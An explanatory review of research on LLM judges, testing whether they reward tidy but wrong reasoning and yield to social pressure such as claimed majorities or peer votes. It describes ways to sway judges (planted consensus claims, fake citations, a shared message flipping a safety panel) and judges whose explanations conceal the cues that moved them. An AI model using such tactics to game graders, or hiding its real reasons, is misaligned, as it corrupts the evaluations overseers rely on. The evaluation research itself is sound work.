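# Do LLM judges reward the form of reasoning over its substance, and does social pressure change their verdicts?

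## What LLM judges do, and the two faults suspected in them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or classifies the output of another model or a person. LLMs are the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The judge receives a prompt containing instructions, one or more answers to evaluate and, usually, the question they respond to. Its verdict may be a number, a preference or a label. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many questions put to chat assistants have no single right answer that a simple program could check.

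Researchers suspect LLM judges of two faults. A judge may give credit for reasoning that is well laid out but wrong, and it may change its verdict when told that others disagree. Either fault would affect the benchmark scores, moderation decisions and training signals that are based on these verdicts.

### Set-ups and uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the three set-ups used in most judging. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, which can be combined with either of the others, the prompt also includes a reference solution for the judge to check the answer against.

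In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring answers singly takes fewer judgments, but the scores can miss small differences between answers and may drift when the operator replaces the judge model. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that without a reference answer, a judge's score moves easily with the surrounding context. A reference helps with that, but a person or model must have worked it out beforehand.

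Benchmarks use all three. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three LLM judges use the known answers to mark responses to two established test sets, MMLU and BBH, as correct or incorrect. The same judges grade open-ended answers by a written rubric. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a pairwise benchmark of 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 compares each new output with a baseline answer written by a different version of GPT-4.

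In moderation, the judge reads a prompt, a reply or a turn of dialogue and labels it safe or unsafe, which amounts to single-answer grading with two possible scores. Hu and Qu (2026) observe in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* that operators increasingly combine the votes of several models. Judges are also used in training, according to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta. The judge's score can serve as a reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the answering model (the model whose output the judge grades) so that its later outputs score higher.

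More recently, LLM judges have been used to check agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. The judge reads the record of a whole run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares such judges with human annotators. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two LLM judges look through runs for reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases. That figure probably understates how well the judges do on ordinary runs, because the researchers picked mostly difficult ones for human labelling.

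### Form and substance

Form is how reasoning is laid out: numbered steps, headings, technical wording, citations, claims of having checked. Substance is whether the claims are true and each step follows from those before it. A short sum shows how the two can separate. A shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25%, and at the till it takes another 10% off the reduced price. What does the customer pay? One answer reads:

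> Step 1: Combine the discounts. 25% + 10% = 35%.
> Step 2: Apply the combined discount. 35% of £80 = £28.
> Step 3: Subtract. £80 − £28 = £52.
> Verification: £52 + £28 = £80. The customer pays £52.

Another reads:

> quarter off 80 is 20 so 60, then 10% thats 8, no its off the 60 so 6. 54

The correct answer is £54. The tidy answer goes wrong in its first step, because the second discount applies to £60, not £80. The rest is correct arithmetic on a wrong total. Its "verification" only reverses the subtraction, so it could not have caught the mistake. The untidy answer contains a slip but corrects it, and every step it finally relies on is right, so a judge that prefers the tidy answer is rewarding form over substance.

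A false step in the reasoning can still lead to a correct result. Ye and colleagues give the example of an answer that argues 3.8 is larger than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true despite the bad reason, so a judge that only compares final answers with a reference will pass it. This matters when grading is meant to show whether the reasoning can be trusted on the next problem.

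Form is normally a fair signal of substance, because people who work through a problem carefully are more likely than careless ones to write the steps down in order. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Formalism Trap*, also assume that structure and truth ordinarily go together, but that they no longer do when an answering model is under pressure to appear to agree with others. This is a plausible assumption of their model, not a measured result.

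Some older evidence suggests that a model needs little training to learn a style that LLM judges score highly. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score from a GPT-4 judge rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some of the gain in the judge's score reflected real improvement. Without such training, models of this family were poor at conversation (in one printed example the larger LLaMA repeats itself instead of answering), and a model that has learned to address the question is more useful even if it knows no more.

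The fault at issue here is that a judge can detect an error but still lets the answer's form outweigh it. A judge that relies on a proof's layout because it cannot check the proof has a different problem. Like a hurried human reader, it is guessing from incomplete evidence, and it will often guess right. The remedy in that case is a more capable judge. Telling the two problems apart requires testing what the judge can do without the flawed answer in front of it.

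Zheng and colleagues did this on a very small scale. GPT-4 misgraded elementary maths problems that it solved when asked separately. On ten questions, each with the two answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6, though it often copied the mistake from the answers into its own working. When it solved the problem in a separate prompt and was then given that solution as a reference, it failed in 3 cases. GPT-4 was therefore able to solve the problems, but seeing the answers interfered with its grading. The test doesn't show whether the form of the answers was responsible, because the wrong answers also contained wrong claims, and either could have misled the judge.

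### Four routes for a social cue

A cue is a feature of the prompt or graded text that should not by itself decide the verdict, such as the order of two answers or the name of the model that wrote one. A social cue reports the opinion of others, such as a majority, a senior reviewer or a group of peers. It can reach a judge by four routes, and a different party controls each one.

The answering model can put the cue in its answer, for instance by writing that its colleagues have confirmed the result. Shehata and Li studied reasoning traces (the written steps by which a model reaches its answer) from models whose prompts described other models as peers. The judge had no information about which peers the prompt had described, so claims of consensus could reach it only through the text it was grading.

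Whoever writes the judge's instructions can also include a cue in them, perhaps unintentionally, as when a system passes on earlier ratings with the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this by adding one line to the prompt, which claimed, for instance, that 90% of people preferred Assistant B's answer. They varied the percentage from 60% to 90%, and the line always favored the worse answer.

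After a judge gives its verdict, a user or another model in the same conversation can push back. In one challenge in *Jagged Judges*, the judge is told that three independent reviewers all disagree with it. The study also includes pushback without any social cue, both as mild doubt and as a counterargument.

The last route is a message that every member of a panel reads before voting, such as a summary of an earlier discussion. Hu and Qu showed six fairly small open-weight models a harmless cooking question, "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and all six called it safe. When the researchers added a message in which six invented peers chose "unsafe" without giving reasons, all six models switched to "unsafe". This example was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such switches happen. But it does show why a shared message is especially dangerous, since a majority vote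 corrects mistakes that members make separately and can't correct one that they all make together.

### Conformity in people

Social pressure also changes human judgments. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, put one unsuspecting student in a room with six to eight others working for the experimenter, and asked each in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of 18 rounds, the others unanimously named a wrong line. People working alone err on this task less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of their choices under pressure, although about a quarter of them never yielded. A single opponent had little effect, three had nearly the full effect, and one truthful ally cut errors by three quarters. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%,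 or 25% when they paid for correct answers.

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, also from 1955, distinguishes two reasons people yield to others. They may accept what others say as evidence about reality (informational influence), or comply with what others expect, possibly without believing it (normative influence). Deutsch and Gerard seated some subjects behind partitions, where they answered by pressing a button. These subjects averaged 5.9 errors over two series of lines, compared with 7.1 for subjects who answered face to face and far fewer for people who judged alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that even without pressure to comply, people treat the judgments of others as information, much as they would a reading from a trusted measuring instrument. When the experimenters offered theatre tickets to the groups with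 the fewest errors, which gave subjects a stake in the group, average errors behind the partitions rose to 12.5.

An LLM judge has no standing with peers to protect, but the distinction still partly applies. A true report that 90% of readers prefer answer B is evidence about B, and a judge that knows little about the topic should give it some weight. In the experiments the reports are made up, but the judge usually can't tell. Deference is a fault when the judge could settle the question from the text in front of it, as with the price of the coat, but follows a bare head count instead. It is also a fault, even when the report is true, if the operator wants an independent opinion, because a verdict that merely repeats the majority's adds no information.

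A judge may also change its verdict out of something like compliance. *Jagged Judges* describes the tendency to give in to conversational pressure as plausibly a side effect of training on human preferences. A single changed verdict doesn't show which explanation is right, but varying who delivers the cue can help distinguish them. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), LLM agents making audit judgments resisted the client and the inducement to side with the client, but deferred to colleagues and to a disinterested outsider. Resisting the client but deferring to the outsider is consistent with treating opinions as evidence, since an outsider with nothing to gain is a more reliable source. However, the study reports that none of the three accounts it considers fits the pattern.

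### A short history of LLM judging

The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues made LLM judging a standard method. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert-level human graders and found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. They also reported the first biases. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. When they padded a list with a reworded copy of its own items, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. They had too little evidence to determine whether judges favour their own answers. They considered some of these biases minor and others fixable, and the method spread quickly.

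In 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* gave a formal definition and classified the methods, and *From Generation to Judgment*, another survey, listed a preference for longer, authoritative-looking and well-formatted answers among the biases that all LLM judges share. In 2025 Ye and colleagues built CALM, a suite of tests for twelve biases. Three of these biases bear on the two suspected faults: bandwagon bias (siding with a claimed majority), authority bias (trusting a citation, even a fake one) and fallacy oversight (ignoring a broken step). In July 2026 Shehata and Li grouped the effects of form and social pressure under the name "Agentic Formalism Trap", adapting a term that Selbst and colleagues used in 2019 for attempts to capture complex social concepts in rigid mathematics. Lukassen and colleagues then ran nine of the CALM tests on five LLMs from 2026 and on older judges, and found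 that swapping the order of two answers hardly changes the newer models' verdicts.

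## How to measure what a cue does to a verdict

The finding about answer order comes from taking cases with a known label, changing one thing in the prompt, asking the judge again and counting the verdicts that change. The count alone is weak evidence of the cue's effect, because a judge may also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. The test therefore needs a control condition that matches the cued one as closely as possible but leaves out the cue.

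### The steps of the test

Lukassen and colleagues took their cases from two datasets that Ye and colleagues built for CALM. The fact-related set has 533 questions in mathematics and science. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers to each question. Both reach the right result, but one is clear and the other is muddled or oddly phrased ("it's like the pen's a dollar, dude"). The alignment set has 439 questions, from coding to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Its labels are less certain, since some rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. This uncertainty affects a judge's measured accuracy, but not how often its verdicts change, which a tester can count without labels.

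The next step is to change only the cue. Some cues are fixed sentences, such as a note about what Assistant A likes to eat, and leave the answers unchanged. Others require rewriting the answer, for instance to pad it or give it an angry tone. Rewriting can change more than the tester intended. For example, an emotional tone may also make an answer less clear, so a judge may have a good reason to reject it.

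Lukassen and colleagues sent the prompts to seven LLM judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o represent the judges of 2024, and GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B represent those of 2026. The prompt lists six criteria for the comparison, among them accuracy and helpfulness, and tells the judge not to be swayed by which answer comes first, how long each one is or what the assistants are called. The judge writes a short explanation and then its verdict. The researchers also sent the same prompts to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text.

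Each judge received 13,251 changed prompts once and the 972 original prompts twice. Repeating the originals is the simplest control, as it shows how often a verdict changes when the prompt doesn't.

Adding a neutral sentence shows how much extra text alone changes verdicts, which repetition can't show. One of the CALM tests adds a note such as "Assistant A identifies as Black", so Lukassen and colleagues also tried a note that called the assistant a software engineer. The identity notes changed 3 of 100 GPT-4o verdicts beyond chance and the neutral note changed 4. Without the neutral note, a tester might have mistaken a reaction to extra text for a small prejudice. The matching control for a message that lists peers' votes is one that lists the same peers without votes.

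### Separating form from substance

The two answers to the coat problem, the tidy one with £52 and the untidy one with £54, differ in both form and substance. A judge may prefer the tidy answer because of the layout, or because it missed the mistake and would have missed it in any layout. To find out which, the tester needs answers that cover all four combinations of sound or broken reasoning with good or poor form. The table shows this two-by-two design with invented acceptance rates for two judges that mark each answer as acceptable or not.

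| Reasoning | Form | Answer to the coat problem | Judge 1 accepts | Judge 2 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | £54 in numbered steps | 90% | 90% |
| Sound | Poor | £54 in a hasty note | 85% | 65% |
| Broken | Good | £52 in numbered steps | 40% | 40% |
| Broken | Poor | £52 in a hasty note | 15% | 15% |

A test that used only broken reasoning in good form would give a false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right) of 40% for both judges, but it wouldn't show how much of that is due to the form. In the last row, where the same mistake appears in a hasty note, the rate is 15%, so good form accounts for 25 points. If the rate had stayed at 40%, the judges' problem would be that they can't find the mistake.

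The rows with sound reasoning are needed to tell the two judges apart. For Judge 2, good form adds 25 points whether the reasoning is sound or broken. It is lenient towards tidy answers, but the gap between sound and broken reasoning is 50 points in either form. For Judge 1, good form adds only 5 points to sound answers, and the gap falls from 70 points in poor form to 50 in good form, so good form hides mistakes from it. If all the answers in a benchmark are tidy, Judge 2's leniency does little harm to their ranking, but Judge 1 is still worse at spotting mistakes than it would be if the answers were in poor form.

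The design works only if the broken versions contain the same false step and each question appears in all four combinations. Otherwise, the mistakes in one combination may be easier to spot than those in another. The versions should also be roughly equal in length.

CALM's test of broken reasoning doesn't meet these conditions. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer to make its reasoning "completely chaotic and incorrect" while keeping the same result. In one printed example, the new answer derives the price of a magazine from a number of unicorn horns, then subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale to get the price of a pen. A judge can reject such an answer for its style without following the argument, so the low error rates of most 2026 judges on this test are weak evidence that they would catch a false step in a tidy solution.

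### Robustness, consistency and excess

Ye and colleagues defined two rates for such comparisons. The robustness rate, RR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the tester adds the cue. The consistency rate, CR, is the share that stay the same when the tester sends the original prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues subtract one from the other to get the excess, E, which is the share of verdicts a cue changes beyond the share that changes on repetition:

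E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

The subtraction can change the conclusion. In the results of Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when model names replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and 85.6% when nothing changed. The names therefore produced no excess changes, though without the second figure they would appear to have changed one verdict in seven.

When the cue breaks the reasoning of the better answer, the verdict ought to change, and the fault lies in the verdicts that stay. A few of these stay only because a random change reversed a correct reaction, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of random changes:

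E = RR − (1 − CR) = RR + CR − 1

If 12 of 100 verdicts stay after the reasoning has been broken, and 3 of 100 change on repetition, the excess is 9 points.

Excess is a cautious measure. Let q be the share of verdicts that the cue changes and r the share that chance changes. With only two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice is back where it started. If cue and chance act independently, the tester sees a change in q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r of the cases with the cue and in r of the cases without it. The difference is

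E = q(1 − 2r)

which can't be larger than q. Suppose a cue changes 20 of 100 verdicts and chance changes 10. Chance reverses 2 of the 20 and changes 8 of the other 80, so the tester sees 26 changes with the cue and 10 on repetition. The excess is 16, although the cue's true effect is 20. Even without independence, E doesn't exceed q as long as chance is equally active in both conditions. For the least consistent of the seven judges, which repeat about 91% of their verdicts on the alignment set, E is about 18% too low under independence.

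### When an excess counts as a bias

The excess E is uncertain because it is computed from a limited number of cases. To estimate this uncertainty, Lukassen and colleagues draw cases at random from their test, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the same size, and compute E again. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They report a bias only if the lower end of this interval is above 0.05, meaning that the judge reacts wrongly to at least 5 of 100 prompts beyond chance.

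Suppose a judge gives 500 verdicts, of which 60 change with the cue and 25 on plain repetition.

- RR = 440/500 = 0.88
- CR = 475/500 = 0.95
- E = 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07, or 7 points

The interval runs from roughly 3 to 11 points, and its exact ends depend on how many of the 25 cases are also among the 60. The cue very probably has some effect, because the interval excludes zero, but the lower end is below 5, so the result fails the rule. Clearing the judge would require the whole interval to lie below 5 points, and Lukassen and colleagues call a result in between unclear. At the same rates, the tester would need about 1,600 cases to raise the lower end to 5.

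Statistical significance alone would be too weak a standard. Among the typed decision models, which rarely change a verdict by chance, 81 of 88 combinations of model and test showed a significant excess, but only 43 met the rule. The threshold of 0.05 is a judgment call. The median 2026 LLM judge counts as biased in six of the twelve tests at a threshold of 0.02 and in three at 0.10. A tester whose judge filters medical advice may want the 0.02 threshold.

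The excess also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Of the 60 changed verdicts in the example, some may be corrupting flips, away from the correct label, and others corrective flips, towards it. Accuracy falls by 8 points if 50 flips are corrupting and 10 are corrective, but stays the same if there are 30 of each, even though 12% of the verdicts have changed. A test should therefore report the excess together with accuracy before and after the cue.

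### Why the cue must appear on both answers

A judge that rewards a cue loses accuracy when the cue is on the worse answer, and one that punishes the cue loses accuracy when it is on the better answer. CALM puts padding on the worse answer, and its examples put citations there too. Lukassen and colleagues tested both positions. The table gives the median accuracy of the five 2026 LLM judges.

| Cue | Without the cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
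|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% |

The judges became less likely to choose whichever answer carried fake citations. A tester who added them only to the worse answers would therefore see accuracy rise by 22 points and might wrongly conclude that the judges had resisted the cue. The judges' reaction may not be a fault, since the citations were invented and some were absurd (one credits Nelson Mandela with a remark on the last step in a young bird's growth). A test with real citations would be needed to decide this. A claimed majority is simpler to test because it openly favors one answer, so telling the judges that most people prefer the worse answer is enough to detect deference.

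The figures for padding and tone also show a ceiling. Judges that already choose the better answer in 97% of cases can gain only three percentage points, so accuracy barely changes when a cue turns them further against the worse answer. Similarly, no cue can raise the score of an answer that already gets 10 out of 10, so the tester should choose answers from the middle of the scale.

### Choices of cases that mislead

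CALM's published data always show the better answer first. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 100% on them, but 50% on the same answers in shuffled order. This is a practical concern for older judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, mostly in favour of whichever answer came first. They therefore showed the better answer first in only half of the cases. A fixed order also mixes the effect of a cue with that of position, because a cue on the worse answer is always on the second one.

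How many verdicts a cue flips also depends on how difficult the cases are. The typed decision models give a probability for each original verdict. In all tests but two, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The exceptions were an emotional tone and a fake citation on the better answer, which flipped even confident verdicts. The LLM judges give no such probability, but their verdicts flip largely on the same prompts. A test made up of close calls will therefore overstate how many verdicts a cue changes in ordinary use, and a test made up of easy cases will understate it.

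If a test includes only cases that the judge got right the first time, accuracy can only fall, and even random changes in verdict count as damage. Rerunning the original prompts reveals this, because accuracy falls even without the cue.

### Why asking for reasons is no test

An easier method would be to check whether the judge's explanations mention the cue. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested this method in *The Silent Judge*. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of Reddit questions and answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair they added labels that, for example, dated one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, or attributed one to a human and the other to a language model. Then they swapped the labels without moving the texts.

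The verdict shift rate measures how much a judge's choices change when the label on an answer changes, and the cue acknowledgment rate is the share of explanations that mention the label. GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of cases when it had the 2025 label and in 42% when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. When the labels were an expert and an unknown source, GPT-4o's shift was 18 points. The acknowledgment rate was zero in every condition, and the reasons given in the explanations were clarity, fluency or completeness.

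*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to six judges and to labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, again with 100 pairs from each source. Some of its results show that the two rates are only loosely connected.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
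| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 or 1950 | Explanations | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or White | Explanations | −3 | 46% |

The date shifted most of Claude-3-Haiku's verdicts on the stories but never appeared in its explanations. Qwen3-235B's explanations often included ethnicity, though its verdicts showed no consistent preference. Anyone who relied on the explanations would have missed the effect of the date and suspected an effect of ethnicity that wasn't there.

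Both studies define the shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip, but compute it as the difference between two selection rates. If 20 verdicts flip towards a label and 20 away from it, the difference is zero although 40 have changed. A large value therefore understates the flips, and a value near zero means only that they don't favour one label. Neither study reports repeating the test with nothing changed. Both ran the judges at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness, but GPT-4o changed almost 5% of its verdicts on the alignment set under the same setting in the Lukassen tests. Random changes of that size can't explain a shift of 30 or 71 points. They could explain the shifts of 3 to 7 points behind part of the claimed ranking of sources (human, then language model, then unknown), as each point is a single pair. The studies also aren't independent, since they share three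 authors and the same recency figures for GPT-4o.

The prompt in both studies lists the choice before the reason, so a judge that follows this order chooses before it explains. Reasoning written before the verdict may also misreport what influenced it. Lukassen and colleagues print one reply in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes that a claimed majority of 90% doesn't change its assessment, and then chooses the better answer. Across the whole test, however, such claims changed 6 in 100 of its verdicts beyond chance, with an interval of 4 to 9.

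## Do judges notice broken reasoning when the form is intact?

Some researchers damage the reasoning in an answer without changing its appearance and check whether the judge changes its verdict, as a good judge should. Others change only the appearance, which shouldn't affect a good judge's verdict.

### Nonsense that reaches the right result

CALM's test of fallacy oversight turns the clear answer's reasoning into nonsense and leaves the muddled answer unchanged. Both answers still reach the correct result, so the test measures whether a judge pays attention to the steps. A judge that looks only at results has no reason to change its verdict.

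The table gives results per 100 verdicts from the October 2026 retest by Lukassen and colleagues. The last column shows how often each judge preferred the muddled answer to the undamaged clear one.

| Judge | Flaws overlooked beyond chance (95% interval) | Verdicts that stayed the same | Muddled answer preferred from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 (31 to 40) | 38 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 1 (0 to 2) | 3 | 1 |
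| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 (4 to 9) | 8 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 (3 to 7) | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 (7 to 13) | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 (2 to 7) | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 (1 to 4) | 3 | 2 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo often missed the broken reasoning, but GPT-4o almost never did. Of the current judges, only Gemini 3.8 Flash missed enough flaws to count as biased, which requires the whole interval to lie above 5.

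Even these figures are probably too high, because the measure counts every unchanged verdict as an oversight. A judge that preferred the muddled answer from the start is right to keep preferring it once the clear answer has been turned into nonsense. If all the initial verdicts for the muddled answer stayed the same, they would account for 6 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 8 unchanged verdicts, but only 4 of Gemini's 11 and 14 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 38.

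The test is also easy because the damaged answers are obviously absurd. The typed decision models lowered the probability of these answers by a median of 0.83.

### One false step in a verified solution

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, made the damage much harder to see. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, with human labels on each step. Every step in the chosen solutions was correct and useful, and the median length was 13 steps. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it.

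Many of the changes are tiny. In one, "add 19x" becomes "subtract 19x". In another, "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24", which is true but the wrong calculation for that step. The other steps, including the last, are unchanged, so a judge that checks only the final answer will find nothing wrong.

The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini (a small reasoning model from OpenAI), all from 2025. In the detection task, the judge reads the solution up to the altered step and decides whether that step follows. In the location task, it reads the whole solution and gives the number of the first faulty step or reports that there is none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the unaltered solutions, where any objection is a false alarm.

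| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging one step** | | | |
| Bad steps detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| False alarms on sound steps | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Judging the whole solution** | | | |
| Damaged solutions reported as faulty | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Damaged solutions with the right step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| False alarms on sound solutions | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

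When the prompt points to the step in question, the judges accept only 5% to 17% of the bad steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 detects the most bad steps but also rejects almost a third of the sound ones, so o4-mini is better at telling the two apart.

On whole solutions, the judges still report an error in about nine of ten damaged cases, but they also report one in roughly half of the sound ones. Length explains some of these false alarms. A judge that wrongly objects to one sound step in ten would object to about 75% of sound 13-step solutions, if its mistakes were independent. If o4-mini checked 1,000 solutions, of which 100 contained a bad step, it would flag 94 of those and 364 of the 900 sound ones at the rates in the table, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

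False alarms also make detection on whole solutions hard to interpret. A judge that objects only to a sound step in a damaged solution gets credit for detecting the damage without having noticed it. Naming the altered step is better evidence, and the judges did so in 56% to 68% of cases. When they reported an error, the step they named was within two places of the altered one in 76% to 81% of cases. On average, they named a step 0.4 to 1.2 places too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

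In the detection task, the bad steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught and more procedural phrases such as "let" and "substitute", which hints at what misled it. It detected 93% to 95% of swapped numbers and operators but 81% of moderate rewrites, a sample of only 37. When it wrongly accepted a step, it tended to call the step "a valid next step" in its explanation without checking it.

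Mittal and Arike conclude that the judge falls back on plausibility, which would be a case of form outweighing substance. But a step written in words may be harder to check than an equation, however well it is written. *C2-Faith* doesn't include the same false step written as a hasty note, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Missing steps

Reasoning can also fail by omitting steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from the same solutions and asked the judges to score the completeness of the rest from 0 to 4. For comparison, GPT-4.1 produced reference scores after being given the complete solution and the deleted steps.

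| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges' scores fall as steps are removed, but too slowly. With 70% of the middle steps gone, DeepSeek-V3.1 still gives three quarters of the solutions a 3 or a 4, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini do so for 57%. The judges are also poor at telling which solutions have lost the most. At this level of deletion, the rank correlation with the reference scores (1 would mean the same order) is 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

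The size of the inflation is less certain than its direction. No person checked the reference scores, and a model that has just read a list of deleted steps may mark a solution down more than the gaps deserve. Some deletions also do little harm, since a competent reader can fill in routine algebra. Still, a solution that reads smoothly gives a judge little sign that steps are missing. The same judge, GPT-4.1, gave the most heavily cut solutions an average of 2.95 when it saw only the remaining steps and 2.17 when it could also see the deleted ones.

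### What a fluent trace does to a wrong answer

In the tests described so far, the judge was supposed to assess the steps. Operators often want to know only whether the final answer is right, and they may show the judge the reasoning trace in the hope that it helps. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether it does by asking ten judges to mark answers as correct or incorrect, once with the trace and once without. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical.

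For one factual question, the answering model, Qwen3-8B, had to name the girl in the music video for Green Day's "21 Guns" and got it wrong. Its reasoning trace contained no evidence for the name, only remarks such as "I believe her name is Amanda Kessel" and "Let me make sure". Weak judges rejected the answer on its own but accepted it after reading the trace.

The next table gives results for Natural Questions, one of the factual datasets, where Qwen3-8B answered only 23% of questions correctly. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, but the table converts them into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

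| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, no trace | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Weak judges accept far more wrong answers when they can read the trace. Tu and colleagues class the last three judges in the table as strong. None of these accepts far more wrong answers with the trace, and two accept far fewer. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that strong judges can use the trace as evidence.

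This is only partly convincing, because these judges also reject more right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges 75.8% of answers correctly without the trace and 84.0% with it, but 77% of the answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 77%. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same error rates would give Claude an accuracy of 81% without the trace and 74% with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 would improve slightly, from 73% to 76%, and Qwen3-8B would fall from 67% to 55%, close to guessing. In this set-up, the trace made Claude stricter without making it better at telling right from wrong. This may be because the traces show how much the answering model was guessing, which doesn't help a judge tell correct guesses from wrong ones.

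The mathematics results show the opposite distortion. With the trace, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the trace. Its agreement with the correct label still rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, because 94% of the answers were right.

The split between weak and strong judges also depends on which model wrote the trace. Seeing DeepSeek-V3.1's traces made all the judges more likely to accept its answers, including wrong ones. Tu and colleagues suspect that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when it is wrong, though they didn't test this explanation directly. If they are right, a strong judge that resists a small model's clumsy reasoning can still be misled by a large model's polished reasoning.

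One experiment disrupted the form of reasoning traces by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The original reasoning and answers were unchanged. With the sentences at the start of the trace, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers in the sample were right, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's acceptance rate fell from 24.4% to 1.0% and Qwen3-8B's from 91.0% to 61.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The same sentences affected most judges less when placed at the end of the trace.

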